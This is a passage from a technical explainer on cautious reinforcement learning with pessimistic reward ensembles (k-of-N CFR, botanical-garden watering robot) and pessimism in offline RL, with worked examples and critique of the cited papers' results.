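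To solve the game, they use *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), an algorithm that improves a policy through repeated play. The regret for an action in a state is how much more the agent would have earned by taking that action and then following its current policy, compared with following the policy from the start. Mohammedalamen and colleagues begin with a random policy and repeat these steps 100 times:

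1. Draw N reward networks from the ensemble.
2. Compute the current policy's return under each network.
3. Average the reward predictions of the k networks with the lowest returns. Call the result r̄.
4. For each state and action, compute the regret under r̄, which is Q(s, a) minus the value of following the current policy from s.
5. Add the regret to a running total for that state and action.
6. In each state, choose actions with probabilities proportional to their totals, counting negative totals as zero.

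For example, suppose the agent sees an unfamiliar image and can label it "7" or ask for help, and its current policy chooses each half the time. If r̄ is 0.05 for "7" and 0.25 for help, the policy is worth 0.15. The regret is −0.10 for "7" and +0.10 for help. If this is the first round, the agent will ask for help every time in the second. Later draws may include networks that favour "7" and raise its total regret again.

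The method works because the adversary picks the worst networks for the current policy. Any other policy would earn at least its own k-of-N score under those networks, since they may not be the worst for it. If the agent's average regret compared with every other policy approaches zero, some of the policies it has used must come close to the best possible k-of-N score.

The pseudocode in the paper differs from this description in two ways. The version in the main text averages the k lowest reward predictions without ranking the networks by the policy's return, although the appendix and the proof do use that ranking. Both versions also add only positive regrets to the total. Under that rule, the total for an action that did well in early rounds would never decrease, and the guarantee would not hold. The proof relies on standard regret matching, which adds up both positive and negative regrets.

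Chen and Bowling had covered only tasks that end after a fixed number of steps. Mohammedalamen and colleagues extend the method to tasks without an end. They show that after T rounds, with probability at least 1 − p, the best policy found so far is within

2U√|A| / [ (1 − γ)√T ] + 4U√( 2 log(1/p) / T )

of the best possible score. U is the largest reward in absolute value, |A| is the number of actions, and returns are multiplied by 1 − γ to put them on the same scale as rewards. In the driving task below, with five actions, γ = 0.99 and T = 100, the first term alone is about 45U. No policy's return can exceed U, so the bound says nothing about those runs. It also applies to the best policy or a randomly chosen one, while the experiments use the last. Better evidence comes from the learning curves, which levelled off well before round 100 and varied little between runs.

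### Asking for help

In the first task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and chooses one of eleven actions. Ten label the digit and earn +1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh always earns 0.25. We can treat it as asking for help, although the agent doesn't know its meaning. The discount factor is 0, so only the immediate reward counts. Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 networks on 60,000 digits, enough to draw 20 new networks in each of 100 rounds. They then showed the agent 10,000 images of clothing and 20,800 letters.

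They planned for the new images in two ways. In the *all-images* version, they ranked networks by the policy's average return over the whole set. In the *single-image* version, they treated each image as a separate task and ranked the networks again for each one. The baseline agent relies on a single network and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. The cautious agent used 1-of-20. They asked for help this often:

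| New images | Single network | 1-of-20, all images | 1-of-20, single image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | about 2% | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | about 1% | 6% | 68% |

The last two columns differ in whether pessimism applies to the policy as a whole or to each state. The network with the lowest average return over 10,000 images may still predict high returns for many of them. When the agent instead ranks the networks for a single boot, the worst network is the one that predicts the lowest return for that boot.

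Even in the single-image version, the agent can hedge by choosing labels at random, because it doesn't assume the lowest reward for each action separately. Suppose m networks each predict +1 for a different digit and 0 for the others. Choosing among those m digits with equal probability earns 1/m on average under every network. This is 0.33 with three networks, which is better than asking for help, but only 0.20 with five, which is worse.

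This simplified calculation also fits the results when Mohammedalamen and colleagues changed the reward for asking for help. With a reward of 0.1, cautious agents asked less often, since hedging over all ten digits already earns 0.1 and asking can't do better. With a reward of 0.5, asking is better than hedging over three digits, and agents asked almost every time they saw an unfamiliar image.

When the 1-of-20 agent did label a letter, it usually chose a digit that looked similar, such as 0 for O. According to a paragraph in the appendix, the agent was more likely to ask for help with such letters, but the published action frequencies support the main text.

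### When no action is marked as safe

A designer could solve the first task with a detector for unfamiliar images and a rule to ask for help. The second task has no help action. Giving label a, from 0 to 9, earns a + 1 if it is correct and −(a + 2)/9 if it is wrong. Label 0 therefore earns +1 or about −0.22, and label 9 earns +10 or about −1.22. If all ten digits are equally likely, every label has the same expected reward:

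(1/10)(a + 1) − (9/10)(a + 2)/9 = −0.1

The cautious choice for an unfamiliar image is a low label, because a wrong low label is penalised less. On clothing, the 1-of-20 and 1-of-10 agents chose lower labels on average than the single networks and the 10-of-10 agent, which averages all sampled networks. The 5-of-10 agent was in between. The order was the same on letters, but the differences were smaller in the all-images version.

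The third task adds a help action whose reward depends on an extra input showing whether help is available. If it is, asking earns +0.05, which is better than any wrong label and worse than any correct one. If it isn't, asking earns −11/9, as bad as wrongly choosing label 9. When help was available, the cautious agents asked for it on unfamiliar images much more often than the other agents did. When it wasn't, they never asked and chose low labels instead. This is good evidence that they had learned from the rewards how to be cautious, since a fixed rule of asking for help would have earned the lowest possible reward when help was unavailable.

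Mohammedalamen and colleagues also varied the amount of training data in the first task and added a little noise to the rewards, so that a single example no longer revealed the constant reward for asking for help. With 1% of the digits, a smaller k/N didn't make the agent more cautious, because the networks hadn't yet learned that asking for help always earns about the same reward. With 10% of the digits, k/N had a stronger effect than with all of them. So an agent needs some experience to find out what is safe, but more data doesn't always make it more cautious.

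### Driving past unfamiliar obstacles

The last task requires planning. A car drives on a two-lane road with a ditch on each side. It can accelerate, brake, change to the left or right lane, or continue as it is, and its speed ranges from 0 to 3. It sees two spaces ahead, so at full speed it drives farther in one step than it can see. Its reward is +1 for each space forward, −2 for each ditch space and −2 times its speed for driving over an obstacle. During training, obstacles appear only in the ditches, but in the new situation they can also appear on the road.

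The agent has therefore learned that hitting something in a ditch is bad and that driving fast on the road is good. At speed v, a network that predicts no penalty for obstacles on the road gives +v for driving over one, while a network that applies the penalty from the ditch gives v − 2v = −v. The worst case is −3 at full speed and −1 at speed 1, so slowing down reduces the harm from a possible mistake and gives the car time to change lanes.

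Mohammedalamen and colleagues kept N at 20 and varied k from 1 to 20, with five runs for each setting. Agents with a smaller k drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds, although nobody had told them to slow down near unfamiliar objects. The least cautious agents almost always drove at full speed.

### Networks that are wrong together

The method detects disagreement between networks, so it can miss errors they all share. If all 2,000 networks label an O as 0, the agent does too, even if a wrong label would be disastrous. The linear cactus model has the same weakness when its starting weights are too similar. Mohammedalamen and colleagues mention other ways to represent uncertainty, such as epistemic neural networks, but don't test them.

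In the driving task, the training data included collisions with obstacles in the ditch, so some networks could extend the penalty for these collisions to the road. When the training data contains no sign of a danger, pessimistic networks can arise only from chance differences in their starting weights and training order. The results on clothing show that these differences can be large enough to produce caution, but we can't infer from them how large the differences will be in another task.

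### Choosing how cautious to be

Mohammedalamen and colleagues leave the choice of k and N to the practitioner, because applications differ in how much caution they need. This reintroduces some human judgement about safety, but two numbers are much easier to specify than a list of hazards. The 1-of-20 setting also produced recognisably cautious behaviour in every task.

The harder choice may be how to rank the networks. Switching from the all-images to the single-image version, with k and N unchanged, raised the share of clothing images on which the agent asked for help from 29% to 89%. When an agent makes thousands of minor decisions, good and bad outcomes can balance out. If one wrong answer could be disastrous, it makes more sense to rank the networks separately for each situation.

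Designers can also measure how much reward caution loses on familiar inputs, where they know the rewards. In the first task, the single-image 1-of-20 agent labelled 96.9% of test digits correctly and asked for help with 2.8%. It earned about 0.976 per digit, compared with 0.994 for the 10-of-10 agent. If no label earns any reward for clothing, asking for help with 89% of clothing images instead of 2% gains about 0.22 per clothing image. Caution then increases the average reward if more than about 8% of all images are clothing.

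Caution reduced accuracy on familiar digits more in the third task. When help was available, the same type of agent labelled only 84.1% of them correctly, compared with 99.3% for 10-of-10. It asked for help with 10.4% and mislabelled the remaining 5.5%. When help wasn't available, it mislabelled 11.5%. Some of these errors were probably hedges towards low labels, on images that less cautious agents recognised easily.

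### Caution that becomes inaction

An agent that always asks for help is safe but useless, and raising the reward for help to 0.5 made the agent ask almost every time it saw an unfamiliar image. The method partly protects against this, because the agent has no reason to be cautious where the networks agree. On an empty road, all of them should predict +1 per space, so the car has a reason to keep moving.

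But unfamiliar situations can also be harmless. If the objects on the road were paper bags, slowing down would only waste time. Mohammedalamen and colleagues define no true rewards for the new situations and instead judge the behaviour by whether it looks cautious. Their experiments therefore show that the agent changes its behaviour in a sensible direction, but not whether it gets more reward as a result.

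### Computing cost and known dynamics

Training 2,000 networks took about 50 hours on a graphics processor for each image experiment. In the driving task, it took about 833 processor hours, while all the runs of CFR together took less than two. Most of this computing time is due to using new networks in every round. Drawing repeatedly from a smaller ensemble would take much less time but would represent the belief less well.

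A simpler method might also be enough, such as averaging the networks' predictions for each action and subtracting a penalty for their disagreement, without solving a game. Mohammedalamen and colleagues compare their agents only with single networks and with less cautious settings of the same algorithm, so it isn't clear how much CFR contributes.

The implementation is also difficult to scale up because it stores the policy as a table with an entry for every state and evaluates the policy exactly in every round. Other researchers have combined CFR with neural networks, which could remove the need for a table.

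The agent also has to know how its actions change the state, even in the new situation. If it doesn't, its best action may depend on everything it has seen so far, because past movements contain information about which model is correct. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the number of decision points for T steps then grows from the order of |S| · T to |S|^(T+1) · |A|^T. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, it grows from 100 to about 10¹⁴. In the example of the car in the snow, the method can handle the road looking unfamiliar, but snow also makes the tyres slip, which changes how the car responds to its controls.

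## A botanical garden with unfamiliar plants

Mohammedalamen and Bowling applied this cautious method to the watering robot, which never sees its reward in the right half of the room. That half contains five kinds of plant that don't occur on the left. The robot watered one of these kinds about as often as ordinary plants when it used a single reward model, but only about a fifth as often with the most cautious setting. Most of this reduction came from averaging many reward models, and a smaller part came from pessimism.

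### The garden

In the *botanical garden* environment, the left half contains four plants and four cacti. Watering a cactus still gives −1, but now the robot can see the penalty. The right half contains four plants, four cacti and four novel plants, and the monitor returns ⊥ for everything the robot does there.

Three numbers, each 0 or 1, encode what is in a cell, so there are eight possible codes. The floor is [0, 0, 0], a plant is [1, 1, 0] and a cactus is [0, 1, 1]. The novel plants have the other five codes: [0, 0, 1], [0, 1, 0], [1, 0, 0], [1, 0, 1] and [1, 1, 1].

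The garden is an easier test than the room where the robot watered cacti. For each of the three positions, the robot in the garden sees rewards for cells with a 1 in that position, so only the combinations are new. In the cactus room, it never saw a reward for watering a cell with a 1 in the third position.

### A pessimistic reward for each state

Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward networks on rewards from the left half, each from different random starting weights. One network took about ten minutes on a fifth of an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, so the whole ensemble took about 83 GPU-hours. Their pseudocode, Algorithm 1, then computes a reward for any state the robot is in:

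1. Draw N networks from the ensemble and get their reward predictions for that state.
2. Average the k lowest predictions.
3. Repeat these two steps T times and average the results.
4. Train the Q-network on this average instead of a single network's prediction.

With N = 10 and T = 50, the 500 networks are just enough for every round to use new ones.

Suppose ten networks predict the following rewards for watering an unfamiliar plant:

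1.4, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, −0.2

With 10-of-10, the reward for this round is the average of all ten values, 0.77. With 5-of-10, it is the average of the five lowest, 0.42. With 1-of-10, it is the lowest value, −0.2. A robot trained on rewards like this last one would leave the plant alone.

### Pessimism without ranking policies

Chen and Bowling rank reward functions by the return of the whole policy. Algorithm 1 instead picks the lowest predictions separately in each state, without computing that return, so a network can give one of the lowest predictions for one plant and one of the highest for the next.

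Algorithm 1 also uses ordinary Q-learning, whereas the earlier pseudocode from Mohammedalamen and colleagues feeds the pessimistic rewards into a regret-matching step that gradually changes the policy. The pessimistic reward in Algorithm 1 depends only on the state, the action and the ensemble, so there are no regrets to add up.

The paper's text still calls the method k-of-N CFR, so the code may do more than the pseudocode. But Mohammedalamen and Bowling report that 50 iterations took less than 15 seconds on an ordinary processor. That is enough time to sort some predictions but far too little to evaluate a policy exactly in a room with this many states, so the pseudocode is probably right on this point.

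The simpler version doesn't need a table of states. It also doesn't need to know in advance how actions change the state, because the robot can walk through the right half and learn everything about it except the rewards. These two requirements had limited the original method to small tasks.

The simplification also makes the robot more pessimistic. For any policy, the k-of-N score adds up the predictions of the same k networks along the robot's path. At each step, the average of those k predictions is at least as high as the average of the k lowest. So the value that Algorithm 1 assigns to a policy can't exceed its k-of-N score, and the two are equal when k = N.

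The gap depends on whether each network's errors cancel out across plants. Suppose the robot waters eight plants, and the networks' predictions for each plant have a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of ten normally distributed predictions is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so Algorithm 1 with 1-of-10 deducts 8 × 0.154, or about 1.23. If the errors for different plants are independent, the sum has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √8, or about 0.28, and ranking networks by the whole sum deducts about 0.44. If a network that is low for one plant is equally low for all eight, both methods deduct 1.23.

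Ranking by return might still be feasible in a large room, because the robot could record a few episodes and add up each network's predicted rewards along them. It would have to repeat this as its policy changed, whereas Algorithm 1 can compute its rewards without using the policy.

### How often the robots watered each plant

Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained robots with 30 random seeds for each method and counted how often they watered each kind of plant per episode. The numbers in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals:

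| Robot | Ordinary, left half | Ordinary, right half | [1, 0, 0] | [1, 1, 1] | [0, 1, 0] | [0, 0, 1] and [1, 0, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 3.28 (3.00–3.56) | 4.13 (3.80–4.43) | 4.01 (0.81–8.02) | 0.10 (0.06–0.14) | 0.01 (0.00–0.01) | 0.00 |
| 10-of-10 | 4.78 (4.44–5.09) | 5.45 (5.08–5.78) | 1.23 (1.10–1.37) | 0.10 (0.09–0.11) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5-of-10 | 4.27 (3.85–4.68) | 4.83 (4.31–5.24) | 0.82 (0.73–0.90) | 0.05 (0.05–0.06) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
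| 1-of-10 | 4.22 (3.83–4.55) | 4.77 (4.41–5.14) | 0.75 (0.69–0.80) | 0.04 (0.03–0.05) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Four of the five novel kinds got almost no water from any agent, so the evidence for caution comes mainly from the fifth, [1, 0, 0]. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that the single model treats it as a "super-plant" because its code is the exact inverse of a cactus's.

All three ensemble robots watered ordinary plants more often than the single-model robot did, even with 1-of-10. Mohammedalamen and Bowling attribute this to the accuracy of ensembles, in which even the worst networks predict familiar rewards well. The order of training may also matter. In Algorithm 1, the reward networks finish training before the Q-network starts. The single reward network, at least in the earlier experiments, trained alongside the Q-network, which had to learn from its changing predictions.

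The single-model robot is a weak baseline. Each half has four ordinary plants that start fully dry and need two waterings each, so at least eight waterings per half would be useful. The single-model robot managed 3.28 on the left, where it could see every reward.

### How much of the drop is due to pessimism?

The main text of the paper compares only the 5-of-10 and 1-of-10 robots with the single-model robot, and reports that these cautious robots watered novel plants up to five times less. But they differ from the single-model robot in both the number of networks, 500 instead of one, and the use of pessimistic rather than average predictions. The 10-of-10 results in the appendix separate the effects of these two changes, because that setting uses the whole ensemble without pessimism.

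Watering of [1, 0, 0] fell by 3.26 per episode from the single model to 1-of-10. Averaging accounted for 2.78 of this drop (about 85%) and pessimism for 0.48 (about 15%). Pessimism looks somewhat better in relative terms, since it removed 39% of the watering that remained after averaging. Most of that further reduction came from going from 10-of-10 to 5-of-10, and the intervals for 5-of-10 and 1-of-10 overlap.

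Pessimism also reduced watering selectively. From 10-of-10 to 1-of-10, watering of ordinary plants fell by only about 12% in each half. For [1, 1, 1], averaging made no difference and pessimism cut watering by more than half, although the counts are tiny. This is reasonable evidence that pessimistic predictions discourage the robot from watering plants it doesn't know, but the effect is much smaller than fivefold.

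### A few robots may explain the average

The single model's average of 4.01 is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.02. The 1-of-10 robot would water [1, 0, 0] about 93% as often as the single-model robots if their true average were 0.81, but only about 9% as often if it were 8.02. The main table gives this ratio as 0.19, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.20. That interval can't include the uncertainty in the single-model robots.

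An interval this wide suggests that the 30 robots behaved very differently from one another. For example, if 27 of them watered this plant 0.8 times per episode and three watered it 33 times, the average would be 4.0 and resampling the robots would give an interval from about 0.8 to 8. In that case, a typical single-model robot would have watered [1, 0, 0] about as often as the cautious robots did, and the ensemble would mainly have prevented rare extreme behaviour.

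This could plausibly happen if a robot still predicts a positive reward for watering a plant that is already wet after two waterings. It could then keep watering the same plant for the rest of the episode. If only a few networks make this mistake, the average prediction of 500 networks will be negative and the robot will move on. Curves for individual seeds in the garden would show whether this happened. Mohammedalamen and Bowling published such curves for two of their other environments.

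The narrow intervals for the ensemble robots also need careful interpretation, because they probably reflect differences in training the Q-network but not differences between ensembles. Training a separate ensemble for each of the 30 seeds would have taken about 2,500 GPU-hours, but the paper reports 83, so all the seeds probably shared one ensemble. A second set of 500 networks would probably have a similar average, though. The larger risk is that all such ensembles have the same flaw.

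### Waterings are not rewards

Mohammedalamen and Bowling don't state the reward for watering a novel plant, so the counts measure the robot's caution but not whether it benefited from being cautious. If [1, 0, 0] is a thirsty fern, the single-model robots treated it better than the others did. The paper also reports no counts for cacti and no total reward.

A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose every watering of an ordinary plant earned +1, every watering of a novel plant earned −1, and nothing else differed between the robots. Adding up the counts gives these rewards per episode, without discounting:

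| | Ordinary plants | Novel plants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 7.41 | −4.12 | 3.29 |
| 10-of-10 | 10.23 | −1.33 | 8.90 |
| 5-of-10 | 9.10 | −0.87 | 8.23 |
| 1-of-10 | 8.99 | −0.79 | 8.20 |

Under these assumptions, the best robot is 10-of-10, which averages the networks without any pessimism. Compared with it, the 1-of-10 robot watered novel plants 0.54 fewer times, but also watered ordinary plants 1.24 fewer times. Its caution would be worthwhile only if watering a novel plant did at least 2.3 times as much harm as watering an ordinary plant does good.

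The assumptions favour 10-of-10, which may not really have earned more. Some of its extra waterings may have gone to plants that were already wet, at −1 each, and the intervals for ordinary plants overlap slightly. But someone who wants the robot to avoid a poisonous plant would accept the loss, while someone who merely wants healthy plants might not. Without the actual rewards, it is unclear which of them the experiment supports.

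### A linear model of the garden

The linear model from the half-watched room shows where the "super-plant" could come from. It adds a weight for each 1 in the code (w₁, w₂ and w₃) to the floor's reward of −0.2. The illustration leaves out dryness, which changes the reward for a plant but not for a cactus, and no linear model could fit both.

Now that the robot sees the penalty for cacti as well as the reward for dry plants, w₁ + w₂ has to be 1.2 and w₂ + w₃ has to be −0.8. As before, the smallest weights that fit are about (1.07, 0.13, −0.93). Plants and cacti share the second number, so the model gives it little weight. It attributes nearly all of the reward for plants to the first number and nearly all of the penalty for cacti to the third. A plant with the code [1, 0, 0] has only the feature associated with a good reward, so the model predicts −0.2 + 1.07 = +0.87.

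The predictions for the other novel plants are close to zero or negative, and the single-model robots watered those plants in roughly the order of these predictions.

Suppose an ensemble of these models starts from random weights with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After training, every model fits the three rewards, but the models can still differ in one way. Adding an amount z to w₁ and w₃ and subtracting it from w₂ changes neither w₁ + w₂ nor w₂ + w₃, so the visible rewards can't determine z, and each model keeps the z it started with. Across the ensemble, z has a standard deviation of 1/√3, or about 0.58.

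For an ordinary plant or a cactus, z cancels out and all the models agree. For [1, 0, 0], it raises or lowers the prediction directly. For [1, 0, 1], it counts twice. The expected values under each setting are:

| Code | 10-of-10 | Standard deviation | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 0, 0] | +0.87 | 0.58 | +0.44 | −0.02 |
| [1, 1, 1] | +0.07 | 0.58 | −0.36 | −0.82 |
| [0, 1, 0] | −0.07 | 0.58 | −0.49 | −0.96 |
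| [1, 0, 1] | −0.07 | 1.15 | −0.92 | −1.84 |
| [0, 0, 1] | −1.13 | 0.58 | −1.56 | −2.02 |

The five lowest of ten predictions average 0.74 standard deviations below the mean, so a 5-of-10 robot would still water [1, 0, 0]. A 1-of-10 robot would just about leave it alone. Neither would water the other four.

The linear model matches the experiment only approximately. With this much spread, almost half of the single models would predict a positive reward for [1, 0, 1], yet none of the 30 single-model robots ever watered it. Either the real networks' predictions for this code vary less, or the networks combine its numbers in a way that a linear model can't. The linear model also doesn't explain why averaging reduced the watering of [1, 0, 0] so much, since its average prediction for that plant is clearly positive. A robot that kept watering wet plants would explain it, but the linear model doesn't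 include dryness.

The model illustrates the choice between the two kinds of pessimism. The codes [1, 0, 0] and [0, 1, 0] add up to the code of an ordinary plant, so their combined prediction contains w₁ + w₂, in which z cancels out. Every model in the ensemble therefore predicts a total of +0.8 for watering one of each. A robot that ranked models by the return of its whole policy would treat this pair as a safe gain. Algorithm 1 with 1-of-10 instead takes the worst prediction for each plant and gets −0.02 − 0.96 = −0.98.

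If both plants are harmful, Algorithm 1 is right. The pair appears safe only under the assumption that the numbers in a code contribute separately to the reward, and the robot has no evidence for that assumption in the right half of the room. State-by-state pessimism gives up reward when the ensemble is right about which errors cancel, but it relies less on the ensemble's structure being correct.

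### Caution depends on disagreement

The result for [1, 0, 0] depends heavily on the starting weights. If their standard deviation is 0.1 instead of 1, the predictions for this plant vary by only 0.058. The expected reward is then +0.82 with 5-of-10 and +0.78 with 1-of-10, so the robot waters the plant in both cases. If the plant is in fact as harmful as a cactus, all the models in the ensemble are wrong in the same way, and caution doesn't stop the robot from watering it.

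In the linear model, a 1-of-10 robot avoids [1, 0, 0] only when the starting weights have a standard deviation of about 0.98 or more. A larger N helps a little, lowering the threshold to about 0.60 for 1-of-100. But if the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, a prediction below zero would be 15 standard deviations from the mean, so no ensemble of a practical size would contain one.

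*Weight decay*, a common training setting, could also remove the disagreement. It pulls all weights slightly towards zero at every training step, to keep a network from relying on large weights. In the linear model, fitting the visible rewards doesn't counteract this pull on z, so after enough training every z would be close to zero and all the models would predict almost the same reward for [1, 0, 0]. Mohammedalamen and Bowling set weight decay to zero in their experiments but don't discuss the choice. Someone who turned it on might lose much of the robot's caution without seeing any change on familiar plants.

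Designers can at least check how much the networks in an ensemble disagree. Mohammedalamen and Bowling measure uncertainty as the variance of the networks' predictions, averaged over the steps where the reward is hidden. Unlike the overgeneralisation ratio, this measure requires no true rewards, so the robot could compute it during deployment. In the garden, the 500 predictions were close together for ordinary plants and cacti but more spread out for an unfamiliar code such as [0, 0, 1].

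High variance doesn't always require a change in behaviour. No robot, cautious or not, watered [0, 0, 1], probably because the networks disagreed mainly about how bad that plant was. Low variance can mean that the networks have learned the right answer or that they all extrapolate in the same wrong way. Averaging over many familiar steps could also hide high variance on a dangerous plant, so it would be better to report the variance separately for each kind of plant.

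### Caution in the room with hidden cacti

No reported test applies the ensemble to the plant-cactus room, where the robot watered the cacti on the right because it had never seen a penalty for doing so. Whether the ensemble would prevent that failure is therefore still unknown. The garden avoids the problem by showing the robot cacti on the left, so it tests caution on a different failure.

The linear model suggests that caution could work there. Fewer kinds of visible reward leave more of the weights undetermined, so the models' predictions vary more. With starting weights of standard deviation 1, the predictions for a cactus have a mean of +0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.22, about twice the spread for [1, 0, 0] in the garden. The expected reward is about −0.5 with 5-of-10 and −1.5 with 1-of-10, so either robot would leave the cactus alone.

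Dryness makes the task harder. The model can fit a separate input for dryness in this room because all the visible rewards come from floor and ordinary plants. With that input, its average prediction for a dry cactus is +1.4, the 5-of-10 value is about +0.5, and the 1-of-10 value is about −0.5. Only the more cautious robot, which uses the 1-of-10 value, would avoid the cactus, and only if its starting weights had a standard deviation of at least 0.74.

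The same pipeline could test this directly, with about the same resources as the garden experiment. The true rewards in that room are known, so the test would also show how much reward the robot gains by avoiding cacti and how much it loses by neglecting plants.

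## Logged data in which only some records carry a reward

The watering robot never saw its reward in the right half of the room, but it could walk around there and learn how the room works. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't act while it learns. It has to work out a policy from a fixed log of past behaviour, such as hospital records or recordings of human drivers. Each record contains a state, an action, the next state and usually a reward. Because labelling is expensive, people often attach rewards to only some of the records, and a reward model can predict the missing rewards.

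### Why a fixed log can mislead

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) separates two problems. The log may lack the actions that a good policy would take, and no algorithm can make up for that. It may also contain a poor action that did well by chance. An offline agent can't try that action again to correct its estimate, as an online agent could.

Suppose one action earns 0.5 on average and the log contains 10,000 trials of it. Twenty other actions earn 0 on average and have one trial each. Every reward has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of those twenty single rewards averages about 1.87, so an agent that picks the action with the highest average reward in the log picks a worthless one more than 99.9% of the time. If the agent first subtracts 3/√N from each average, where N is the number of trials, the good action scores about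 0.47. A worthless action then needs a reward above 3.47 on its single trial to beat it, and the chance that any of the twenty does so is about 0.5%.

### How much pessimism can lose

The guarantee for pessimism is easiest to derive when the agent already knows how its actions change the state and is unsure only about rewards. Let r(s, a) be the true expected reward and r̂(s, a) the prediction. Suppose we also have an error bound Γ(s, a), so that r̂ and r never differ by more than Γ for any state and action. The pessimistic agent chooses the policy π̃ with the highest return under r̂ − Γ. Write J(π, f) for the expected discounted sum of f along the path of policy π, and π\* for the best policy under the true reward. Then:

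1. J(π̃, r) ≥ J(π̃, r̂ − Γ), because the true reward is never below r̂ − Γ.
2. J(π̃, r̂ − Γ) ≥ J(π\*, r̂ − Γ), because π̃ is the best policy under r̂ − Γ.
3. J(π\*, r̂ − Γ) ≥ J(π\*, r) − 2J(π\*, Γ), because r̂ is at least r − Γ, so r̂ − Γ is at least r − 2Γ.

Together, these give

J(π\*, r) − J(π̃, r) ≤ 2 × expected value of [ Γ₁ + γΓ₂ + γ²Γ₃ + … ]

where Γ₁, Γ₂ and so on are the error bounds along the path of π\*.

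For example, suppose the robot makes a single decision, whether to water a dry plant or a dry cactus:

| | True reward | Prediction | Γ | Prediction − Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | +1 | +0.9 | 0.2 | +0.7 |
| Cactus | −1 | +1.4 | 2.5 | −1.1 |

A robot that acts on the predictions waters the cactus and gets 2 less reward than it could. The pessimistic robot waters the plant and loses no reward, although the guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.4. The prediction for the cactus is off by 2.4, but the error doesn't affect the guarantee because the best policy never waters a cactus. Raising Γ for the cactus to 100 wouldn't change the pessimistic robot's choice.

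Uncertainty about the plant can change the robot's choice. If Γ for the plant were 2.1, watering it would score −1.2, and the robot would water the cactus instead.

Without the penalty, a similar argument gives a weaker bound. The loss is at most the sum of Γ along the best policy's path plus the sum along the chosen policy's path, which is 0.2 + 2.5 = 2.7 in the example. The second sum can be large because an agent that maximises predicted reward tends to choose actions whose rewards are overestimated.

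All of this assumes that Γ bounds the error. If Γ for the cactus were 0.3, watering it would score +1.1, and the robot would lose 2, exceeding the guaranteed maximum of 0.4. Ensemble spread, which stood in for Γ in the botanical garden, can be too small in the same way. Some violations are harmless, such as underestimating the reward of a bad action, because step 1 fails only if predictions on the chosen path are too high by more than Γ, and step 3 only if those on the best path are too low by more than Γ.

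If the monitor never shows a reward, and nothing is assumed about how that reward relates to the visible ones, a valid Γ has to come from the known range of rewards. If rewards lie between −1 and +1, a prediction of 0 needs Γ = 1, which makes r̂ − Γ the minimum reward, as in Monitored MBIE-EB. The guarantee still holds, but it is weak. For the household robot that could reach the kitchen through the study or along the corridor, it allows a loss of 2 when the study is the better route, whereas the actual loss was at most 1.17.

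### When the agent must also learn the dynamics

An offline agent usually has to learn from the log where its actions lead as well as what they earn. For this case, Jin and colleagues define Γ as a bound on the error of a whole Bellman update, which combines the reward with the estimated value of the next state. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step of the task and works backwards, subtracting Γ from each estimated action value. For a task of H steps without discounting, the loss is at most

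2 × expected value of [ Γ₁ + Γ₂ + … + Γ_H ] along the path of π\*

with probability at least 1 − ξ, where ξ is the largest allowed probability that Γ fails as a bound.

This result has the same form as the one for known dynamics, and the same two consequences follow. The log only needs to cover the actions on the best policy's path well, but someone has to supply a valid Γ. Jin and colleagues provide one for *linear MDPs*, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. They also prove that, in this setting, no other algorithm can improve on theirs by more than factors that depend on the number of features and on H. If the log covers the best path well, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of logged episodes.

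The penalty is an exploration bonus, such as the β/√N of MBIE-EB, with its sign reversed. A review of the theory, *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), calls a penalty proportional to H/√N too pessimistic. It recommends one based on how much the reward and the next state's value vary, which penalises actions with predictable outcomes less.

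### Labelling the rest with zero

The simplest way to fill in missing reward labels is to set them all to zero, after shifting the task's rewards so that the lowest is zero. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this often works.

In one set of tests, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper had to learn to move forward from 10,000 labelled records and about a million unlabelled ones. The records came from an expert, a mediocre ("medium") or a random policy. Yu and colleagues trained the robot with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which discourages actions that are rare in the log. These are the average scores over ten seeds, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level:

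| Labelled | Unlabelled | Labelled records only | Zero labels | Zero labels, reweighted | True rewards for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
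| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

Labelling the unlabelled records with zero reward worked better than discarding them in five of the seven cases. In the first exception, with expert and medium data, the true rewards gave an equally low score, so the extra data was probably the problem, not the labels. In the second, with medium and random data, the zero labels lowered the score. The reweighted version keeps only the unlabelled records with a high estimated action value, and it scored higher than using the labelled records alone in every case.

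Yu and colleagues also compared zero labels with a learned reward model. On Hopper with expert and random data, the reward model scored 67.6 and zero labels 78.6, averaged over three seeds. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze, the reward model scored 0 in both mazes, while zero labels scored 82.7 and 33.1. On four door and drawer tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, the success rate was 56.4% with zero labels, 41.0% with the reward model and 33.4% with labelled records alone. A check of the unlabelled data found that about 60% succeeded at the task in question, so many of the zero labels were wrong.

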